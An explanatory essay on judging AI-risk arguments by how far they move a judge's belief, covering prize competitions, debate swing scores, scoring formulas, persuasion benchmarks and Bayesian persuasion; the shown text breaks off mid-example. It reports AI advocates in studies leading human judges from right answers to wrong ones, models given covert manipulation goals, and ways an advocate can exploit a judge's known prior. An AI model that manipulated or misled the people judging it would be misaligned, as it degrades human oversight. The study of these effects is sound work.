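# Judging alignment arguments by whether they change a judge's mind

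## What it means to judge an argument by whether it changes a mind

Many methods for evaluating arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) count an argument as good if it changes what a chosen person, panel or model believes. A 2022 prize competition is an unusually explicit example. The Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 15%, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any human job) by 2070. Nick Beckstead announced the competition and offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%. By catastrophe he meant that humanity loses control of AI systems and as a result goes extinct or drastically curtails its future.

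The *judge* is the person, panel or model whose belief or verdict decides whether an argument succeeded, in this case the fund. The *advocate* is the person or model that makes the argument, in this case each entrant. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Beckstead described his credences as fair betting odds, at which he would be roughly indifferent between betting for the claim and against it, and said they were not based on a detailed statistical model. The *prior* is the judge's credence before hearing an argument, here 0.15, and the *posterior* is the credence afterwards. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, which in an experiment the experimenters know and the judge does not. The fund's question also has a correct answer, but nobody knew it in 2022.

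### Three scores for one argument

The *belief-change criterion* rates an argument by how much it moves the judge's belief from prior to posterior. The *verdict criterion* counts an argument as successful if the judge's final decision favours it, whatever the judge believed before. Accuracy is a separate measure that compares the judge's answer or credence with ground truth.

An invented example shows how far these can differ. An advocate argues that a computer program contains a security flaw, but the experimenters know it doesn't. Three judges report their credence in a flaw before and after reading the same argument, and answer "flaw" if their final credence is above 0.5. The last column gives the squared distance between credence and truth, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

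| Judge | Prior | Posterior | Belief change | Verdict | Squared error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 | No flaw | 0.04, then 0.20 |
| Waverer | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.10 | Flaw | 0.20, then 0.30 |
| Believer | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 | Flaw | 0.81, then 0.85 |

The argument changed the sceptic's belief the most, but the sceptic still rejected its conclusion. The believer accepted the conclusion, but would have answered "flaw" without reading the argument, and had only 0.10 of *headroom*, the distance a credence can still move before it reaches 0 or 1. The flaw was not real, so all three judges ended further from the truth than they began. If it had been real, the priors, posteriors and verdicts could have been exactly the same, but all three judges would have moved closer to the truth. We therefore cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the argument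 made the judges' beliefs more accurate.

A debate can have one winner by belief change and another by majority verdict. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The series polls its audience before and after, and the side that gains support wins. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for the opponents. It also carried a headline from the news site The Hub that the crowd considered AI an existential threat, with a few people persuaded otherwise. About two thirds of the audience had supported the motion at the start, so Bengio and Tegmark would have won by simple majority even after the swing.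 Three points is also a very small margin for declaring a winner, particularly since the voting system failed in the hall and the organisers collected the second vote by email.

Nobody can yet check the Munk motion against ground truth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 that could be checked, and asked 68 people to judge whether they were true. The researchers had selected half the participants for mainstream views on the disease and half for sceptical ones. Each participant gave an answer and a confidence rating, talked with an AI system, and answered again. In one arm of the study, the system argued alone for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Researchers call this protocol *consultancy*.

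In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the advocate argued for the wrong one. After three rounds, only 49.3% of those judges were still right, so the advocate had reversed about 71 correct judgements. Arguing for the truth did give the advocate some advantage. In the 83 sessions where the judge began wrong and the advocate argued for the right answer, 74.7% of judges ended up right. A score based only on how many minds changed would rate the advocate as very effective in both groups, at 51% and 75%. An accuracy score would rate the first group very poorly, because every changed mind there went from a right answer to a wrong one.

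Larger experiments suggest that this is not limited to COVID claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models, and checked the facts the models cited. Training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If listeners had been screening out false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

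### Why use a judge's belief at all

Many of the questions that matter in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have no answer that anyone can check in time, so arguments about them can't be scored by ground truth, even though results like these favor doing so. Besides the 2070 question, the Future Fund asked whether artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2043 and by 2100, but entries closed after three months, long before those dates. The fund also couldn't have waited for the catastrophe question to resolve before awarding prizes, because a catastrophe might leave no one to pay or be paid.

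Some answers are hard to check even when the evidence is available. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranges tasks by how much a human can do with them. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others but can recognise success, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. In harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to spot even with an explanation attached, and the only available signal may be the judgment of a human who has heard someone point the flaws out. A judge is needed here because there is no known answer to check against, but that lack also makes the judge less reliable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training language models on feedback from other models, warns that without an "objective truth anchor" a model judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from the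 merely plausible.

Deferring to experts does not avoid this problem, because the experts disagree, and someone who has to act must still decide whose case is better. Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, and in 2023 they argued opposite sides of the Munk Debate.

That need to act is the most practical reason to care about what a judge believes. Beckstead wrote that different answers would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He said explicitly that the fund did not regard its judgement as authoritative for anyone else. It wanted information that would change its decisions. Those decisions followed from its beliefs, so a correct argument that did not change its beliefs would not change how it allocated the money.

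There is a mathematical case as well, though it depends on a strong assumption. Call a judge calibrated if claims to which the judge gives a credence of 0.35 turn out true 35% of the time, and likewise for every other value. For a judge who is calibrated both before and after hearing an argument, the expected fall in squared error equals the expected square of the belief change. Take the fund's prior of 0.15, and suppose that reading an essay will leave it at 0.35 one time in three and at 0.05 otherwise, which averages out at 0.15:

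- Expected squared error before reading: 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275.
- Expected squared error after reading: ⅓ × (0.35 × 0.65) + ⅔ × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.1075.
- Expected squared belief change: ⅓ × 0.20² + ⅔ × 0.10² = 0.02, which is exactly the improvement.

For this judge, larger belief changes mean more accuracy on average, and measuring them doesn't require knowing the ground truth. The link to accuracy depends on the judge staying calibrated after listening to an advocate. An entrant who stands to win $500,000 if the judge lands on 0.35 has every reason to leave out evidence that points towards 0.05. A judge who treats the essay as a fair sample of the evidence will then land on 0.35 too often, and the equality fails. A judge who allows for the selection can in principle stay calibrated, but the people in the COVID consultancy sessions evidently did not allow for it enough.

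### Four designs

Prizes for changing a funder's mind apply the belief-change criterion most directly, since the payment depends on how far the funder's credence moves. Under the main rule, an excellent argument for the view the funder already holds earns nothing. Beckstead acknowledged the objection that this encourages people to disagree with the fund. He thought the problem was hard to avoid, and set aside smaller prizes for work that became the standard reference on a question without moving the fund's credence past a threshold.

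In a *debate*, two advocates argue opposing answers before a judge. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, had the judge pick a winner, which is the verdict criterion. Researchers who test the idea usually choose questions with known answers and report how often the judge gets them right. That adds ground truth, but the figure is hard to interpret without the judge's prior accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is among the few studies that record it. Its human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after. Guessing would have brought them up to 50%, so they could have made part of that gain without learning anything from the debate. When the language model Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, its accuracy fell from 85.26% before the debate to 78.95% after,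 though the drop falls short of conventional statistical significance. Anyone comparing only the final scores would conclude that debate worked better with the model, but the evidence points the other way. Some other experiments have judges answer the questions with no debate at all, as a baseline.

*Persuasion benchmarks* measure how far a model can move people, or other models standing in for people. Many use belief change, but often to measure a danger, so a high score is often bad. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, who rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after either chatting with a model that had a covert goal or reading a slanted set of information cards. The researchers treat the extra change that the model produces as a proxy for harm. They call it "persuasive efficacy" rather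 than manipulation because good evidence and trickery can both shift a belief, and the measure does not distinguish the two. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, gives the example of one model that gives a patient facts for a healthcare decision and another that frightens the patient into a bad one. Both could produce the same score. To detect manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues had to count manipulative tactics separately, and the count did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds. Such scores now matter more because Google DeepMind (2025) added to its safety framework a risk threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs substantially in high-stakes settings.

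A model can also score low on a persuasion benchmark because of the method used or because it refused to try. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published methods on the same fifteen models. Of the eight that gave reliable results, four scored belief change, and the rest scored either the argument itself or what the listener did. The average correlation between the resulting rankings was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two methods and last on another. It also refused every round of a game that required it to trick a partner into saying a codeword, and the researchers scored refusals as zero.

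In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design the questions or tests that should settle their dispute, so each side is both advocate and judge. Ideally, the participants write down beforehand how each possible result would change their beliefs, and by how much. This combines belief change with accuracy, because the test supplies a piece of ground truth that both sides have agreed to accept, and how far their beliefs move shows how much of the dispute rested on it. If neither side moves, the collaboration may still have been useful, because the participants now know that their disagreement lies somewhere else. The hard part with AI risk is finding the test, because anything that resolves within a year or two tends to bear only loosely on what happens by 2070.

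## Measuring how far a judge has moved

A belief-change score needs at least two answers from the same judge. The experimenter asks a question to elicit the judge's prior, presents the argument, asks the question again to elicit the posterior, and computes a score from the two answers. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used this procedure in a trial that later studies often build on. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against the theory in a conversation of about eight minutes, after which the participant rated the statement again.

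How the experimenter asks for the prior can change it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey in which a research group asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button showing a range. The people who used buttons gave much lower probabilities, even before reading any argument. The group guesses that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

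### Five scores for the same move

Write *p* for the prior and *q* for the posterior. Five common scores are:

- **Raw difference:** q − p.
- **Change normalised by headroom:** (q − p) / (1 − p) if the credence rises, and (q − p) / p if it falls.
- **Log-odds change:** ln[q / (1 − q)] − ln[p / (1 − p)].
- **Jensen-Shannon divergence:** H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)], where m is the midpoint of p and q, and H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures the uncertainty in a credence x.
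- **Switch of side:** 1 if the judge's yes-or-no answer changes, otherwise 0.

Suppose one argument moves a judge from 50% to 60%, and another moves a different judge from 90% to 99%. As before, a judge answers "yes" only above 50%.

| Score | 50% to 60% | 90% to 99% | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.10 | 0.09 | First argument |
| Normalised by headroom | 0.20 | 0.90 | Second argument |
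| Log-odds change | 0.41 | 2.40 | Second argument |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.007 | 0.032 | Second argument |
| Switch of side | 1 | 0 | First argument |

The first argument wins on two scores and the second wins on three, although both are scored from the same answers. The first argument's win on whether the judge switched sides depends on how the experimenter treats a credence of exactly 50%. If 50% counts as undecided, neither judge switched sides.

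Log-odds have the clearest justification as a measure of how strong the judge took the evidence to be. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The first judge behaved as if this ratio was 1.5, and the second as if it was 11. A reader commenting on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the list that AI Impacts drew on for its survey, asked for odds for this reason. Evidence with a ratio of 2 moves a judge from 50% to 67%, but moves a judge at 99% only to 99.5%. Someone comparing raw differences would conclude that the judge at 99% had nearly ignored the evidence.

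Log-odds give too much weight to small differences near 0 and 1. A change from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as one from 50% to 91%, yet few people can tell 99% from 99.9% by introspection. One of AI Impacts' respondents went from 26% to 0%, an infinite change in log-odds, even though they rated the argument *for* AI risk 4 out of 5 for compellingness.

Normalising by headroom, which means dividing a change by the largest possible change in that direction, avoids infinities but can give small and large changes the same score. One of the methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues tested does this with a simulated listener's ratings of a claim from 1 to 5. A listener who goes from 4 to 5 gets the maximum score, the same as one who goes from 1 to 5.

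Jensen-Shannon divergence is useful when a question has more than two answers, because it compares whole distributions. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, used it to score how far one language model shifted the beliefs of another. But it doesn't show the direction of the change. A fall from 50% to 40% scores the same as a rise from 50% to 60%, so an argument that backfires can look persuasive unless the researcher also reports the direction.

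I don't think one of these scores is right for every purpose.

The raw difference matters to a funder that spends in proportion to its credence, while a regulator who must approve or reject a system needs to know whether judges switched sides. Researchers should at least choose the score before they see the answers, since the choice can determine which argument wins.

### What else changes the second answer

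People often fail to give the same number twice. AI Impacts' respondents changed their answers more in both directions when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot again without remembering it. This random variation tends to cancel out over hundreds of judges, but not for a single judge, such as a fund deciding whether an essay has changed its view.

When experimenters select judges by their first answer, regression to the mean biases the measured change. Costello and colleagues kept only participants who rated their conspiracy theory above the midpoint. Some of these people probably usually answer near the midpoint and happened to answer high that day. Their second rating would tend to be lower even if nobody had argued with them.

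Judges may also report a change to please the experimenter, particularly when the argument makes the hoped-for answer obvious. A ceiling effect, by contrast, hides persuasion when a judge starts so close to full agreement that the scale leaves little room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in a 2026 contest and found that the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who started with fairly low agreement (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those who started with fairly high agreement (the 75th). They note that the smaller lead may partly reflect a ceiling effect.

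A control group lets researchers subtract influences that should be about the same in both groups, such as regression to the mean and the effect of answering twice. Costello and colleagues assigned 40% of their participants to talk with the model about a neutral topic instead. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.04% in this group and by 21.43% in the treatment group. After adjusting for prior belief, the effect was 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In a second experiment with 2,286 people, it was 12.3 points. The comparison doesn't remove the wish to please if only the treated participants can tell what the researchers want. It also can't measure a shift in judges who have no room to move on the scale.

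The choice of score still matters in a controlled trial. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated participants ended below the midpoint, against 2.4% of the controls. That is a large effect, but nearly three quarters of the people who heard the case against their theory still ended at or above the midpoint.

### Surveys of AI-risk arguments

AI Impacts used a more demanding control. It surveyed about 570 people in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Each person gave a probability of catastrophe, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. AI Impacts introduced one of the eleven, a dummy, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

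In the main poll, 20% of people raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. If each person who changed their probability had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap as large as 20 to 15 would occur roughly 7% of the time. The music argument, which was irrelevant, ranked third from the bottom at raising probabilities but third from the top for being compelling, so people's ratings of an argument were a poor guide to its relevance.

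The text shown alongside an argument also affected how judges changed their minds. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the overall movement was upward. The first poll was very small, but the reversal suggests that a belief-change score reflects everything the judge read, including the objections.

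The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because advocates use it so often in public. A reader pointed out a likely reason. The text gave 5% as an example of the substantial probability that experts put on extinction, while respondents had started with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. Someone at 24% who learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to move down. So a negative score does not show that the argument was bad or that the judge misunderstood it.

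The arguments that raised probabilities most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or change happening too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival agent ranked lower. But this ranking is uncertain, and AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy". If the 500 people were spread evenly, about 45 read each argument and only about 16 of those changed their answer.

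A longer and livelier presentation seems to move people more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard book talk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

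Participants' median probability of catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because people chose among seven ranges and the researchers replaced each range with its midpoint, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to the next. Most people (61%) did not change their range. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

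Familiarity with the subject made a clear difference. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference isn't explained by experts having less room to move up. A plausible explanation is that the experts had already taken the arguments into account, in which case the belief-change criterion partly measures how new an argument is to the judge.

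The study's main weakness is that it had no control group and the advocate was also a co-author. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher risk, even though the poll was anonymous. People whose probabilities rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that these people really changed their minds, but a persuasive atmosphere could raise both reported probability and confidence.

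An AI-risk message can also change people's willingness to act, as well as their beliefs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. A reader could accept an argument about extinction and still be more willing to act on one about jobs.

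### The Munk Debate as a swing score

A swing score is the raw difference for a whole audience, calculated as the share supporting a motion after the debate minus the share supporting it before. At the 2023 Munk Debate on AI, 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and 33% opposed it. The published result afterwards was 64% to 36%, which gives the three-point swing. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, records that the video of the event had shown a larger shift, to 61% against 39%. The blog Global Nerdy reported a 4% gain for the opponents, and rounding could explain the difference from the three-point figure.

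A swing is a net figure, but Munk Debates summarised the result on its news page as "only 3 percent" of the audience changing their opinions. If the same people voted both times, 3% is the smallest share that could have changed sides. At the other extreme, all 33% who opposed the motion could have come to support it while 36% went the other way, so 69% of the audience would have changed sides. The debate could therefore have persuaded almost nobody or most of the audience, and the organisers would need to link each person's two votes to find out how many.

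It is possible that nobody switched. Von Wendt notes that outsiders don't know how many people replied to the emailed second vote. If 70% of the opponents replied but only 61% of the supporters did, the result would be 64% to 36% without anyone changing their mind. Losing the debate, or going home before the email arrived, might make supporters a little less keen to vote.

Before the debate, 92% of the audience had said they were prepared to change their minds. For the same reason, a three-point swing doesn't show that they were wrong about their willingness to do so. The measure also misses changes in credence that don't change a vote. A supporter whose credence fell from 95% to 55% would have voted the same way both times.

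Bengio and Tegmark could gain at most 33 points, while LeCun and Mitchell could gain up to 67. Swing scoring is sometimes presented as a way to be fair to the less popular side, and it does stop a side from winning merely because the audience already agreed with it. But it also gives the side that started out more popular less room to show that it argued well.

### Whether the change lasts

Most scores come from an answer that the judge gives minutes after the argument. Costello and colleagues questioned their participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since just after the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, so the researchers also recalculated the effect as if they had all returned to their original beliefs, and it was still 12.7 points.

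Other experiments have found much more fading. In their 2025 experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. The 2026 contest between AI systems and human persuaders had a longer follow-up of five to ten months. The AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI systems' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

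The length of the delay can't be the whole explanation, because the conspiracy effect held up better after two months than the political effect did after one. This may be because Costello and colleagues' model answered the specific evidence each participant had given for their belief, whereas the political conversations promoted a stance the researchers had assigned. None of these trials tested that explanation directly.

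Fading can also change how two methods compare. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), conversation with an AI tutor corrected misconceptions better than a textbook did at first, but by two months the tutor's effect had faded toward the textbook's, which was smaller but steadier. Both still beat a neutral control. The tutor's explanations may have been easy to follow, and so convincing in the moment, without much changing how people thought about the subject. Or the effect of any single session may simply decay.

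Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Persistence is weaker evidence that the argument was sound, since people can also remember a false claim for months.

A large effect in an experiment may also fail to appear in everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation inside a survey shifted support for a proposal by about 21 points in the assigned direction. When an AI assistant instead tried to persuade people subtly during eight weeks of ordinary use, the estimated shift was 1 point, with a margin of error that included zero. One possible reason is that people seldom had conversations where the assistant could bring up the issue. A score from a survey session is therefore weak evidence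 of influence in settings where the judge may never hear the argument.

### Reading a model judge's belief

When the judge is a language model, the experimenter can ask what it believes, but the reply may be misleading. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, point out that a model can reject an argument in its written response even though its answer to the underlying question has shifted. They therefore ignored the written response to each persuasive message. Instead, they asked the model the question separately, told it to answer only "Yes" or "No", and read the probabilities it assigned to the first token (a word or word fragment) of its answer.

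Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" a probability of 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.72 by the two answers' total of 0.96 gives a credence of 0.75. Huang and colleagues kept these checks out of the conversation history so they could not influence the model's later replies. This is an advantage over human judges, who remember their first answer and may try to be consistent with it.

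The researchers read the probabilities but counted only reversals of the answer. A model whose probability for its answer fell from 0.95 to 0.55 would have counted as unchanged. They chose this measure because it is easy to reproduce over thousands of questions, and left finer scales to future work.

Huang and colleagues also found that asking models to state their confidence made them give in to false claims sooner, though they had expected it to make the models more resistant. The six models they tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that asking about a belief can change it. A first-token probability also measures only how the model answers one particular wording, and it is unclear whether a model judge can stand in for a human one.

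### Nine methods on fifteen models

In a comparison published in October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues found that persuasion benchmarks mostly don't rank models in roughly the same order, as they should if they measure the same ability. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine methods. The average correlation between two rankings was only 0.25, where 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

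The methods disagreed even though they all used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, wherever they needed a simulated listener, and GPT-4o wherever they needed a separate model to grade the results. Random noise explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raised the average correlation only to 0.29. Most of the agreement came from the weaker models, which many methods placed near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, which regulators and safety teams most need to compare, the average correlation was 0.00.

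Refusals account for part of this. When the researchers excluded refused attempts instead of scoring them as zero, the average correlation rose to 0.34. More than half of that rise came from excluding a single case, Claude Fable 5.1's refusal to play the codeword game.

Some refusals were harder to spot. One method asks a model to write a paragraph supporting a false answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. These corrections lowered its original score and made it look like a poor persuader. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that argued for the false answer, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models.

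General capability also affects how models rank. Dementaviciute and colleagues combined each model's results on two tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions, into a capability score. This score had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from the method that normalises opinion change by headroom, so an ordinary benchmark would have given them much the same ranking. For the false-claim method, the correlation was −0.57 because more capable models declined the task more often. When the researchers controlled for capability, the average agreement between methods fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

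Agreement between methods seemed to depend more on the task than on the kind of score. Methods that shared a kind of score, such as belief change or the listener's behaviour, agreed with each other at 0.13, while methods with different kinds agreed at 0.30, a difference that could easily be chance. The five methods that asked for ordinary persuasion agreed at 0.56, and the three that asked for manipulation agreed at only 0.03. Eight methods are too few to settle this, and much of the gap between the two kinds of task disappears after allowing for refusals or capability. But anyone who uses a low manipulation score as evidence that a model is safe to release should first check how often the model tried to manipulate. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, including indirect ones, so that readers can tell whether a model was unable to manipulate or refused to.

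## How an advocate can exploit a judge's known starting belief

An advocate who knows a judge's prior knows how far the judge's belief can move in each direction and how strong an argument must be to change the verdict. How much the advocate can gain from this depends on how well the judge reasons. A well-informed advocate can influence even a judge who makes no mistakes, but only within exact limits. Those limits no longer hold if the judge forgets that the advocate chose the evidence.

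### Conservation of expected evidence

An ideal judge updates by Bayes' rule. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) is the posterior after seeing E. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if the claim is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it at all. Before looking, the judge has two possible posteriors, one for finding E and one for not finding it. Their average, weighted by how likely each is, comes to

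P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H).

A judge's expected posterior equals her prior. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation, and on the discussion site LessWrong it is known as "conservation of expected evidence". LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that this rule constrains the size of changes as well as their direction. Suppose a judge at 0.90 thinks a forthcoming report has an 80% chance of raising her credence to 0.95. She must then expect the other 20% of cases to lower it to 0.70 on average, because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

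A judge who can predict which way an argument will change their belief should therefore already have changed it in that direction. Someone who is certain that an essay will leave them more worried about AI has a reason to be more worried before reading it.

If an ideal judge's prior is well calibrated, the raw difference between posterior and prior averages zero whatever evidence the advocate presents. An advocate rewarded in proportion to that difference therefore can't gain on average by presenting evidence cleverly, but one who needs the judge's belief to cross a threshold can.

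### Persuading a judge who makes no mistakes

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether an advocate can benefit from persuading a judge who reasons perfectly and knows the advocate's motives. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, and the model assumes she convicts. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty.

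The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the result honestly. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation settles the question completely, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with something less informative: an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this gives:

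| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's credence in guilt | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. Nobody has lied to her, and she makes no error, because half of the people she convicts are guilty and 0.5 is therefore the correct credence in each one's guilt.

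But the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She is right about 70 defendants (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. Her credences do become more accurate, with expected squared error falling from 0.21 to 0.15. For a calibrated judge, larger belief changes still mean more accurate beliefs on average, but an advocate can arrange the changes so that the verdicts don't improve.

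The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision switches when her credence reaches 0.5. Any certainty above that point would be wasted, so the best investigation brings her exactly to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that how much an advocate should reveal depends on the shape of the advocate's payoff. The advocate should reveal everything if the payoff rises ever more steeply with the judge's credence, and nothing if it rises but flattens out. In the LessWrong post *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist writing about the dangers of persuasive AI makes the same point about the payoff's shape.

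The model makes the strong assumption that the prosecutor can't hide an unwelcome result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it by citing rules that come close to enforcing it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. They also prove that an advocate who is free to hide results can't do better against a rational judge, so 60% is the most the prosecutor can achieve even where the rules are looser.

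The plan depends heavily on knowing the prior. Suppose the judge's prior is 0.25. A result pointing to guilt then raises her belief in guilt only to about 0.44, so she acquits everyone, and the prosecutor's success rate drops from 60% to zero. A cautious prosecutor could design the investigation for a prior of 0.25, so that it points to guilt for only one in three innocent defendants. A judge with a prior of 0.3 would then convict 53% of the time. A judge who keeps her prior private therefore makes the advocate choose between a smaller gain and the risk of gaining nothing. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a version of this problem where an experienced judge knows the prior probability of guilt and an inexperienced prosecutor does not.

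### The general limits

The prosecutor's 60% comes from a simple formula. Write *m* for the prior and *t* for a target above it. If the judge ends at *t* or higher with probability *P*, her average posterior is at least *P* × *t*, since credences can't be negative. That average must equal *m*, so

*P* ≤ *m* / *t*.

For a target below the prior, the same reasoning applies to the judge's credence that the claim is false. This starts at 1 − *m* and must reach at least 1 − *t*, so the probability of bringing her to *t* or lower is at most

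(1 − *m*) / (1 − *t*).

An advocate who completely controls the investigation can reach both limits. To push a judge up, the advocate leaves her belief at either *t* or 0, and to push her down, the advocate leaves it at either *t* or 1.

| Prior | Target | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 or above | 60% |
| 0.30 | 0.90 or above | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 or above | 10% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 or below | 78% |
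| 0.95 | 0.50 or below | 10% |

The same arithmetic caps how often an entrant should expect to win a prize such as the Future Fund's from an ideal judge.

These probabilities assume that the judge's prior is calibrated, and they average over true and false claims. An advocate who can prove a true claim may succeed every time. The limit for false claims is much lower, and a more demanding threshold lowers it further. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. If the judge convicts only at 0.9, at least nine in ten of the defendants she convicts must be guilty, so the prosecutor can get at most about three innocent defendants convicted, or 5% of the 70. With a threshold of 0.5, the prosecutor could get 43% of the innocent defendants convicted.

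### When the judge ignores how the advocate chose the evidence

Real judges often take what they see at face value. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the judge thinks the two rates are equally likely. Someone flips it 20 times and gets 10 heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% rate by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so a judge who sees all 20 flips still gives each rate a 50% chance.

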